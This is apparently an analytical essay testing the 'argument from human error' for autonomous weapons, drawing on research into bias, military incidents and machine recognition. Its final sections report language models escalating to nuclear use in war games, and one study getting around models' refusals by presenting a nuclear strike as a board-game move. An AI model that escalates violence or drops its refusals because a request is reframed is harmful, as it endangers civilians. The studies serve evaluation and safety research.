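Nobody has had practice at recognising a real nuclear attack. Early-warning officers see many false alarms and harmless launches and can become good at recognising those, but they also need to recognise an attack, which they have never seen. A national leader has even less practice, and must also judge whether a rival government intends to start a war. Kahneman and Klein mention the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political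 forecasts. A leader may do better at judging whether an attack is under way, because that is a much shorter-term task, but a strong hunch would not be evidence that the leader is right.

The two conditions also pose a problem for *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), which proposes that armies train soldiers' judgement and intuition so that they can responsibly use AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect. A soldier could plausibly learn to sense when a system is likely to go wrong, but Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain such systems within months or weeks. Each new version could make different mistakes, and intuitions learned on the old one might then mislead the soldier.

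### Training people out of biases

Early attempts to reduce biases by training had little success. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, report two experiments with better results. Each participant had a single training session, either playing a computer game or watching an instructional video. One experiment covered confirmation bias, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character, and the belief that one is less biased than others. The other covered anchoring and two further biases. The games let players practise and gave them feedback on their own errors. The researchers measured bias again straight after the training and at least two months later:

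| Training | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | at least 32% | at least 24% |
| Video | at least 19% | at least 19% |

The participants also improved on types of problems the training had not covered. However, people may avoid a bias when a psychologist's questionnaire reminds them of it but still fall back into it at work.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether debiasing training improved the decisions of 290 graduate students. Some students trained before solving a business case for one of their courses, and others trained afterwards. The case asked students to decide whether to enter a car race, and the researchers modelled it on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Nobody told the students that the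 case was connected to the training. According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 19% less likely to choose to race, which was the worse option. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* gives the figure as 29%, and adds that the effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11. The course timetable determined who trained first, so better students might have signed up early. But the effect remained when the researchers compared only students who trained the day before the case with those who trained the day after.

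This is good evidence that training can carry over to a decision that isn't labelled as a test. But it is only one field experiment, as PsyPost points out, and the students were in a classroom, with no enemy and no need to decide within seconds. Other methods have done less well. In an experiment with 154 people, one group learned about ten biases by comparing examples, and four weeks later had improved only on statistical problems.

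Heller thinks soldiers in combat are almost impossible to debias. He cites reviews which found that urging people to take more care, or teaching them that biases exist, did little good. Training in statistics helped, but mostly with simple tasks. The US Army looked at techniques such as considering the opposite of a decision before making it, and concluded that soldiers in a fight may not have time for them. Klein and colleagues mention two older experiments that support the army's view. Training in systematic methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but there was no sign that the methods helped when time was short.

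Heller's discussion of debiasing leaves out the experiments with games and videos. They count against his broader claim that there is no evident way to substantially reduce the biases that matter most to soldiers, since confirmation bias is one of those biases. They do not refute what he says about firefights, because a soldier who meets a stranger in a doorway has little time to question assumptions. Officers who follow a car for eight hours have about as much time to do so as a student with a business case.

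He also relies on the study of ships' air-defence officers who ignored how common hostile aircraft were. Experienced officers in that study were as biased as trainees, which counts against Klein's 1997 claim that experienced people do not show the biases found in laboratories. But the finding shows only that ordinary service had not removed the biases, because the study did not test training designed to remove them.

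### The US Navy's TADMUS programme

The USS Vincennes disaster led the US Navy to set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced officers in simulations of crowded coastal waters mostly decided as Klein's model predicts, by matching what they saw to something familiar. The officers also made basic mistakes, such as confusing aircraft with similar identification numbers, like 7003 and 7033, and remembering descending aircraft as climbing. Some formed a view of an aircraft early and kept to it whatever the aircraft did next.

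The researchers designed a new display to address these weaknesses. It showed each aircraft's past movements, so that officers did not have to remember them. One panel was meant to counter confirmation bias by listing the evidence for and against the current judgement about an aircraft, along with the assumptions behind that judgement. Eight expert teams each went through two scenarios with the display and two without it.

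With the display, teams picked out more of the important aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario, and were more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim their fire-control radar at more targets, which suggests that they had not simply become quicker to treat everything as hostile. But Morrison and colleagues do not report how often the teams fired on harmless aircraft, so the trial does not show that the display would have saved the airliner. They also could not measure the effect of the panel on confirmation bias separately from the rest of the display.

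TADMUS nevertheless weakens one of Heller's arguments. He accepts that changing the situation in which people make decisions can reduce the influence of emotion, but says that armies cannot do this because combat imposes the situation on them. That is largely true of a street fight, but a ship's crew sees an approaching aircraft almost entirely through equipment that the navy chose and can redesign.

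### Checks by other people

Organisations can also try to catch an individual's error before it does harm. The simplest way is to require two people to agree. In an American missile launch centre, for instance, two officers must turn their keys together.

Suppose an officer wrongly approves 1 in 100 attacks on harmless targets and correctly approves 90 in 100 attacks on real threats. If two officers like this judge independently and both must approve, they will wrongly approve only 1 in 10,000 attacks on harmless targets. But they will approve only 81 in 100 attacks on real threats, so the rule also stops more attacks that should go ahead. If the second officer copies the first officer's decision half the time, wrongful approvals rise to about 1 in 200, and half of the reduction in wrongful approvals is lost.

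The two-key rule protects well against one officer who wants to start a war, but not against a mistaken order from the president, because both officers would check only whether the order was authentic. Independent confirmation protects against bad information. It worked well in November 1979 because the satellites and radars did not share the fault that had put false missiles on NORAD's screens.

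A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack its own side's plan or assumptions. After the Kabul strike, the Air Force inspector general recommended adding people to strike teams to do this. Klein invented a quicker version, the *premortem*. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. They then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for junior people to voice doubts. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because people think of more objections when told that a failure is certain, but they give no figures showing that it prevents bad decisions.

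Checklists need the least time. They help a frightened or tired person remember what to do, but only if the checklist's author foresaw the problem. Nobody had foreseen the problem that arose in the false alarms of June 1980.

### High-reliability theory and The Limits of Safety

Researchers disagree about how far such safeguards can make a dangerous organisation safe. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did hazardous work with remarkably few accidents. These included the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where very young crews with high turnover landed jets on a short, moving deck. The researchers attributed the carriers' safety to overlapping checks, constant training, and a culture in which even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing. Their work became the basis of *high-reliability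 theory*, which holds that good organisation can make serious accidents extremely rare.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will happen sooner or later, whatever managers do, in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where trouble spreads quickly from one part to another.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of an accidental nuclear war fits both, since Perrow expected such accidents to be rare. Sagan therefore looked at close calls and found several in which a safeguard had caused the danger.

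Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots thought that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

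In another case, the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked or had only lost communications. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the sea ice several kilometres from the base, with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, American commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, much as they would have expected in a real attack.

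Sagan later described three ways extra safeguards can backfire. A new component can cause the others to fail, as the bomber at Thule might have done. People take less care when they know somebody else is also checking. An organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. He also argued that military units learn too little from their mistakes, because commanders have careers to protect and secrecy makes errors easy to hide.

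La Porte replied that Sagan had set up a straw man. He wrote that the Berkeley group had described some organisations that worked unusually well and had never promised that others could avoid accidents by copying them.

La Porte's point matters a great deal for nuclear command because the people who would handle a nuclear attack can only rehearse, so an unsafe procedure may go unnoticed for decades. A carrier's crew, by contrast, lands real aircraft every day at sea, which gives it the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. Sagan's cases show that adding another check does not automatically improve safety, but they are not evidence that safeguards do more harm than good overall, because he looked for failures and nobody can count the accidents that the same safeguards prevented.

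### Which decisions improve

Training and better equipment can help most in air defence, because crews can rehearse on the consoles they will use, and engineers can redesign those consoles to prevent known mistakes. On land, much depends on the time available. Officers planning a strike can apply debiasing training, consult a red team and review the video again. In a sudden encounter, soldiers must rely on habit. Practice may improve those habits, but no study described here shows that it removes most of the error in real combat. Early-warning officers can learn to detect faulty equipment. A leader's decision about launching is the hardest to improve, because nobody can tell whether rehearsal has made the leader better at it.

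The second premise of the argument from human error is therefore doubtful for air defence and planned strikes, fairly plausible for close combat, and strongest for nuclear launch. But machines will not always do better at decisions that people cannot learn to make well. Simple formulas often beat experts where the cues are weak, mainly because formulas are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which the formula did better in 63, the experts in 8, and neither in 65. They add that building such a formula requires conditions that are unlikely to change and a body of similar cases. Programmers have no more real cases of nuclear attack to learn from than presidents do.

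## Fear, anger and mercy in combat

Soldiers who know the law of war may still break it when they are terrified or enraged. Ronald Arkin argues that a robot could behave better because it would feel neither fear nor anger. His opponents reply that it would feel no pity either, and that pity sometimes makes a soldier hold fire or refuse an order. Both sides can point to real cases, but neither has good figures on how often emotion saves lives in war or leads to deaths.

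### Arkin's robot without fear or anger

Fear leads soldiers to shoot early, because waiting to find out whether a stranger is armed could get them killed. Heller summarises three experiments. In one, high anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantrymen by 20 to 40%. In another, soldiers on a realistic course fired at more targets, both friendly and enemy, under high stress, which the researchers attributed to self-preservation. The third tested police officers on suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. Anxiety nearly doubled the officers' rate of wrong decisions, to almost 20%.

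Fear would not impair a robot's aim, but the robot would wait for better evidence before firing only if its owners programmed it to. To protect a robot that cost millions, an army may set it to fire as early as a frightened soldier would.

Worse, anger can make a soldier attack people he knows are harmless. According to research that Heller cites, people angered by one event tend to blame others who had nothing to do with it. A soldier who loses a friend to a roadside bomb may later take revenge on an uninvolved shopkeeper. Arkin lists the desire for revenge after heavy losses among the causes of war crimes. A robot would not have that desire, but Arkin's list also includes weak leadership, unclear orders and an enemy that is hard to identify, and a robot could still receive an unclear order.

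### The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq

Arkin's main statistical evidence is a US Army study, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. They also interviewed commanders and held focus groups. The study was the Army's fourth on mental health in the war and the first to ask about ethics. The Pentagon published it in May 2007.

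About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting or kicking them, or had damaged their property unnecessarily. About a third had insulted or cursed at civilians. Some of the other answers differed between the two services, as reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, the Sun Journal and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn:

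| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that all noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would not report a team member for mistreating a civilian or needlessly destroying property | about half | about two-thirds |
| Knew someone seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty in their team | 62% | 66% |

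The finding most useful to Arkin is that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, according to Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general (*U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*, 2007).

Very angry troops could be twice as likely as others to mistreat civilians without anger causing most of the abuse. Suppose a third of the troops were very angry, and exactly twice as likely as the others to mistreat civilians. If the overall rate was 10%, it was 15% among the angry troops and 7.5% among the rest. Even if anger caused the whole difference, calming everyone down would cut the overall rate only from 10% to 7.5%. The survey can't establish that anger caused the difference, because heavy fighting might have made the same men both angrier and more violent.

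The survey has other limits. Troops may have hidden abuse from an army team, so the true rate could be higher. But officials chose the units most exposed to combat, according to *us army military ethics and problems* (2007), so the results probably overstate the problem in the army as a whole. The torture questions measured opinions, and many who approved of torture may never have hurt anyone.

The larger problem for the debate about autonomous weapons is that the survey hardly covers targeting. Soldiers hit and curse at people and break things while searching houses and running checkpoints. A weapon that selects and attacks targets would not take over that work, and the 10% figure does not measure how often soldiers shot the wrong person. Arkin has also suggested that robots could monitor the soldiers around them and report abuse, which might help with the reluctance to report that the survey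 revealed. An unarmed robot with a camera could do this.

Others blamed superiors more than the soldiers' emotions. Human Rights First, an American campaign group, blamed senior civilian leaders for confusing troops about torture. The Jesuit magazine America, writing about the killing of Iraqi civilians by Marines at Haditha in 2005, pointed to light penalties and a policy that made protecting one's own troops the overriding duty. Leaders who hold those priorities could program them into a robot. They could also reduce soldiers' anger without robots. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* links anger to repeated and extended tours. Only 5% of the soldiers surveyed had taken rest leave within the region, although they had been deployed for nine months on average.

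### Soldiers who hold their fire

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected soldiers' memories of having an enemy in their sights and not wanting to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature", and Orwell did not fire. He admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

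These "naked soldiers" were all lawful targets, so the cases show that some soldiers are unwilling to kill people whom the law allows them to kill, though Graves's reluctance to shoot did not save the man in the bath. The cases don't show how many soldiers feel this way, because writers tend to record unusual moments.

A famous set of figures suggesting that restraint is normal in combat is poorly supported. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the military historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical Second World War battle, partly because of an inner resistance to killing. He said this came from interviews with hundreds of infantry companies. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no such statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied him did not remember him asking who had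 fired. Even accurate figures would not have measured mercy, because many soldiers hold fire when they can't see a target or don't want to reveal their position.

Heller, by contrast, writes that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, but in his footnote he says only that 90% of soldiers in the Vietnam War shot at the enemy. Soldiers who fire into a tree line with everyone else may still hesitate to shoot a man who is holding up his trousers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often soldiers spare a lawful target.

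### The argument of Programmed to Obey

In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law at least as well as soldiers do. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always decline to fire, whether from pity, principle or whim. A weapon programmed to attack everything it lawfully may would never decline. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that a war fought with such weapons could use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. Their argument holds even if soldiers rarely show mercy.

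Despite the paper's title, their argument is mainly about declining to use lawful force, and only indirectly about refusing criminal orders. They value the soldier's freedom to depart from what soldiers are expected to do in war.

They concede that much better performance by machines could outweigh the loss of this freedom. They also concede that engineers might build a weapon that sometimes refrains as people do, but they see few signs that states plan to build one.

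The second concession weakens the argument considerably. Armies already give their troops orders stricter than the law, and could do the same with machines. For example, they could program them to ignore lone soldiers far from the fighting, or send out fewer of them. Shany and Shereshevsky describe one way of programming an autonomous weapon, and a careful army could choose another. Machines would still remove restraint that nobody ordered, such as Orwell's. If the freedom to show such restraint matters only because it saves lives, the size of the loss depends on the figures that Marshall failed to provide. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom also matters in itself, as part of human dignity.

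### Refusing criminal orders

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation, saw the bodies and realised what was happening. He landed between a group of soldiers and some villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out, and his crew rescued a child from a ditch full of corpses. His angry report to his superiors helped end the killing. Robert Maples, a machine gunner, later testified that he had refused Lieutenant William Calley's order to shoot villagers.

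My Lai provides evidence for both sides. The soldiers had lost comrades to mines and booby traps in the preceding weeks, and many of them obeyed orders to kill, as Arkin's account of revenge would predict. The conduct of Maples and Thompson supports the claim that people sometimes recognise a wrongful order or attack and refuse to go along with it. Nobody had ordered Thompson to shoot, but he went beyond refusing to take part and intervened against his own side. His anger seems to have helped him do it.

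Some philosophers argue that a machine without moral judgement could not resist a criminal order. Heller replies that engineers could program it never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its operator says. Arkin's design would require two people's permission to change such permanent rules. A lieutenant like Calley could frighten a young soldier but not rewrite the software, so this would be a good defence against such an officer.

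A rule against attacking civilians would offer less protection against a commander who controls how the machine identifies them. Several soldiers testified that their captain had told them before the attack that everyone left in the village would be the enemy. A machine programmed to treat everyone there as the enemy could have killed the villagers without breaking its rule. A government that wants a massacre can write the rule itself, and would no longer need hundreds of soldiers to cooperate.

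Heller also thinks that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians armed groups murder. He cites a list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed. Those killings show that human conscience often fails. But an illegal order that soldiers refuse usually causes no deaths, and many killers act without orders, so we can't use the list to work out what share of illegal orders soldiers obey.

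### Two children with toy guns

Human Rights Watch uses an imaginary case to show why a soldier needs to understand people. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game. An autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

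Heller first replies that the soldier may need only to recognise the guns as toys. He cites a commercial system that can identify some types of weapon, such as semi-automatic rifles, with nearly 95% certainty. This does not show that the system could tell a rifle from a good plastic copy. He also points out that a machine might translate the mother's words when a foreign soldier could not. But he accepts that if the guns look real and she says nothing as clear as "toy" or "play", a human would be better able to understand the scene.

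Heller then makes the soldier more realistic. The man is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and recently saw a close friend killed. Noisy fighting surrounds him, and the boys are 15. To spare them, Heller says, he has to see that the mother is afraid, not angry, realise that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. If he had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, he would get all four right 66% of the time, and at 80% per step, 41% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a soldier might spare the boys because he hesitated, but they show how an ability that works well in calm conditions can fail in combat.

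Human Rights Watch's version shows that obeying the law can depend on understanding fear and play, which a machine may do badly, but it leaves open whether real soldiers would usually understand them in time. Heller's version shows that a soldier can have an ability and fail to use it under fire. It does not establish that a machine would do better. He puts the soldier in the noise of battle without considering how well the machine's microphones would work there, and making the boys 15 also makes the scene harder for a machine to interpret.

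The best case for the machine is that its owners could program it to hold fire until someone shot at it. The boys would then survive even if it misidentified them as insurgents. The same rule would give real insurgents the first shot, which an army might accept for an unaccompanied robot but probably not for one guarding a convoy.

American rules let troops fire in self-defence when they detect "hostile intent", defined as the threat of imminent use of force. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) found that mistakes about hostile intent were a major cause of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan and Iraq. This supports Heller's doubts about the ideal soldier. However, the clinic notes that the problem is worse where troops do not know the local society and fighters are hard to tell from civilians. A machine that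 feels no fear or anger could still make many of the same mistakes if it lacked the same knowledge.

### Heller's replies on compassion

Heller argues that the law does not require compassion. Soldiers must not deliberately attack civilians, whether or not they pity them, and they may kill an enemy combatant who has not surrendered and is still able to fight. He is right about the law, and Shany and Shereshevsky agree that sparing a lawful target is optional. But unlike Heller, they conclude that people's willingness to do less than the law allows gives extra protection. The legal point therefore can't settle whether losing that protection would matter.

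Heller also argues that negative emotions outweigh compassion. Pity can't restrain a bombardier at 25,000 feet who never sees the people below. He says it also can't prevent mistaken killings, which he considers the most common kind. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. But reluctance to kill may make a soldier look again and notice a mistake. Heller's view of the balance is plausible for armies that massacre civilians but much less certain for a disciplined army, because nobody has counted the killings that pity prevented.

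Finally, Heller argues that compassion can cause harm. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view. After some debate, they scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might have gone on to kill prisoners or Jews, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, even if it was defending its country from invasion.

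The danger to the soldiers' comrades was real, but the rest is speculation, because the same German might have surrendered a week later. Heller shows that mercy is not always right. Alex Leveringhaus, a philosopher who defends mercy, already accepts this and gives the example of a militia about to commit a massacre.

An enemy can also exploit compassion. In *Ethics, Combat, and a Soldier's Decision to Kill*, Wead (2015) describes an 18-year-old American driver in Iraq whose commander orders him not to stop for anything, even children. The enemy puts children in the road hoping that soldiers will stop. If the driver stops out of pity, he may endanger his convoy, but if he obeys, he may kill a child. Replacing him with a machine would not remove the dilemma. The enemy could also exploit a machine that always stopped for children, and building one that never stopped would mean that somebody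 had decided in advance to run them over.

### Emotion as a defect and as information

A soldier's own fear is little guide to whether a stranger is armed, and it can make him shoot on weaker evidence. The fear he sees in other people can inform his judgement. The mother's fear, for example, is evidence about the children. Heller thinks a machine might recognise her expression as well as a person could, but might not understand the likely reason for it.

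People may need feelings of their own to make sense of such evidence. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who kept their intelligence but lost much of their emotional response, and then made disastrous decisions about money and work. He argued that human reasoning depends on emotion, though researchers still dispute this explanation. Even if he is right, a machine might reach good decisions in another way.

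*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published but did not endorse, goes further in defending emotion. It argues that even anger keeps violence tied to people, who can eventually decide that enough blood has been spilled. This is a reason to keep people in charge of whether a war continues, but a weaker reason to have them fire each shot, because leaders could also order machines to stop.

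Arkin himself treats only some emotions as defects. His proposed robot has a software version of guilt, a number that rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. But the number can rise only if the robot detects the harm, so it would not rise if the robot killed a farmer and continued to classify him as a gunman.

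## How AI systems perform at military decisions

Arkin's robot with software guilt is a design, and a design cannot show that machines make fewer wrongful attacks than people, which is the third premise of the argument from human error. Testing that premise means separating the task of recognising objects, such as telling a tank from a tractor, from the task of judging what to do, such as whether to attack the tank while a family shelters beside it, or how to answer an enemy's ultimatum. Engineers usually build different software for each task. They train recognition programs on labelled images. Researchers have recently tested the judgement of *language models*, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing.

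### Recognising targets

Developers measure a program's recognition accuracy on a test set of labelled images that they did not use to train it. The accuracy they report is an average, so it depends on which images they collected. Suppose a program is right 97% of the time in clear weather and 75% of the time in fog. On a test set with nine clear images for every foggy one, it would score 94.8%. An army that used it through a foggy month would get accuracy closer to 75%, even though the developers had reported the test result correctly.

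Two of the accuracy figures in this debate come from company marketing. In a 2023 article, Heller supported his confidence in machine vision with a claim of 94.78% accuracy at recognising objects, and with a weapon detector that was "nearly 95%" certain, which he cited in the case of the boys with toy guns. Schwarz and Renic traced the first figure to publicity from Malong Technologies and the second to a promotional video. Patriot One, the detector's manufacturer, designed it to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

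Schwarz and Renic do not show that either figure is false. But even if the 95% figure is true, most of the people the detector flags could be unarmed when few people carry guns. Suppose it is right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and that 10 of the 1,000 people in a market carry guns. It would flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the unarmed ones, so roughly five out of six people it flagged would be unarmed. If dust and bad light cut its accuracy to 85%, it would flag about 149 unarmed people.

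Schwarz and Renic list other difficulties besides bad weather. People's bodies vary, cameras produce blurred or missing frames, and the same action looks different from another angle. Violence is especially hard to recognise because researchers have too few recordings of it, violent acts differ so much from one another, and some harmless acts, such as friends wrestling for fun, can look violent. Schwarz and Renic also quote Paddy Walker's warning in a British defence journal that data only slightly different from the training data can confound a weapon that relies on machine learning.

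An enemy makes the problem worse by trying to fool the program. A soldier who learns that it looks for gun barrels can wrap his own in cloth, or attach a pipe to a farmer's cart to draw an attack. Camouflage mostly causes misses, but an army that keeps missing disguised fighters will be tempted to lower the program's threshold for flagging someone as a target. The program would then flag more farmers by mistake.

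Heller conceded in 2025 that machines may not yet be better than people at recognising objects, and that states must not rely on manufacturers to judge whether a weapon is lawful. But he argued that doubts about data and testing apply equally to soldiers, because no army can train people for everything they will meet. He also pointed out that scientists have reduced bias in AI in several civilian fields.

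Soldiers and programs both do worse in unfamiliar places, but not necessarily equally, because they fail in different ways. Someone who has seen a few pickup trucks will usually recognise one under snow or netting, while a program trained on clean images may not. But the program does not tire, so it will do as well in its thirtieth hour of work as in its first. Nobody can work out from general principles which will make more mistakes in a given place.

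Bo noted that many states still find it difficult to train a system to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded. This is compatible with Heller's view that distinction depends mostly on visible signs, because machines can do badly even at a task that requires only recognition, particularly when they have few images to learn from. A wounded man lying still, for example, may look much like a sniper.

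### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine ought to provide better evidence than any test set. Some drones used there have *terminal guidance*, in which a person picks the target on a video screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch. This lets the drone hit the target even if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are only partly autonomous, because a person selects the target.

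A high hit rate for these drones would say little about premise 3. It would show how often the software kept hold of a vehicle that a person had chosen, and not how often it would have chosen a lawful target by itself. To compare a fully autonomous weapon with soldiers, an investigator would need to know:

- what the weapon selected without help
- what each object turned out to be
- how many real targets the weapon passed over
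- how soldiers did at the same task in the same conditions

The armies have good reason to keep such records secret, as manufacturers do to publish only the favorable ones. Even Heller treats the comparison as still to be done, so his version of premise 3 is a prediction when applied to targeting on land.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Judgement is harder to test than recognition because most decisions in a crisis cannot be scored as right or wrong. Researchers have instead put language models into war games and recorded which options the models selected.

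*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to two studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models govern invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

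Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three later models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Every nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended.

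Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | At least threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
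| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three events. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated its less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

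GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four matches against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight matches. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

The rules of the game account for some of this aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models received the result of each turn, so they could learn that escalating gained territory. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, whereas a real country that was attacked first could still fire back. Every game had a winner, even when it involved all-out nuclear war. Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation, for instance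 with a warning to the attacking side that its opportunity might not come again.

Payne responds to a similar worry, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. But those differences do not show that any of them would be as aggressive under rules that made nuclear war a disaster for everybody. No humans played the game, so the 95% figure cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

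Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. If so, fear may make leaders slower to start a nuclear war, although it makes soldiers shoot too early. Armies might delegate both kinds of decision to AI. Payne also offers a more mundane explanation, that the models learned from Cold War writings that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

### A gentler test with unstable answers

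Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, published a much larger test in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied which real country was deciding, and in some versions they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

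Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to these scenarios. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

Payne's 95% is higher partly because it is a share of games, not of single decisions. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from his rules, his deadlines, and the way each side's moves provoked the other's. A model that seems restrained when it gives advice once may therefore be much less restrained over a long crisis.

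Jensen and colleagues' most troubling result is that models often answered the same prompt differently when asked again. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek switched in this way on 42% of the prompts, and Google's Gemini on 13%. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

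These results weaken one of the better reasons for trusting machines, because language models evidently lack the consistency that helps simple formulas beat experts. Some of the inconsistency arose because the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary and shuffled the order of the options each time. Engineers can turn off most of the variation. But no two real crises would be described in exactly the same words, so a model whose answers change with small differences in the question would still be unreliable.

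### From a game to a real crisis

A model's move in a game is weak evidence of what it would do in the field, partly because the move depends heavily on how researchers pose the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which one country can destroy another with no risk of retaliation. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. The prompt did not mention civilians.

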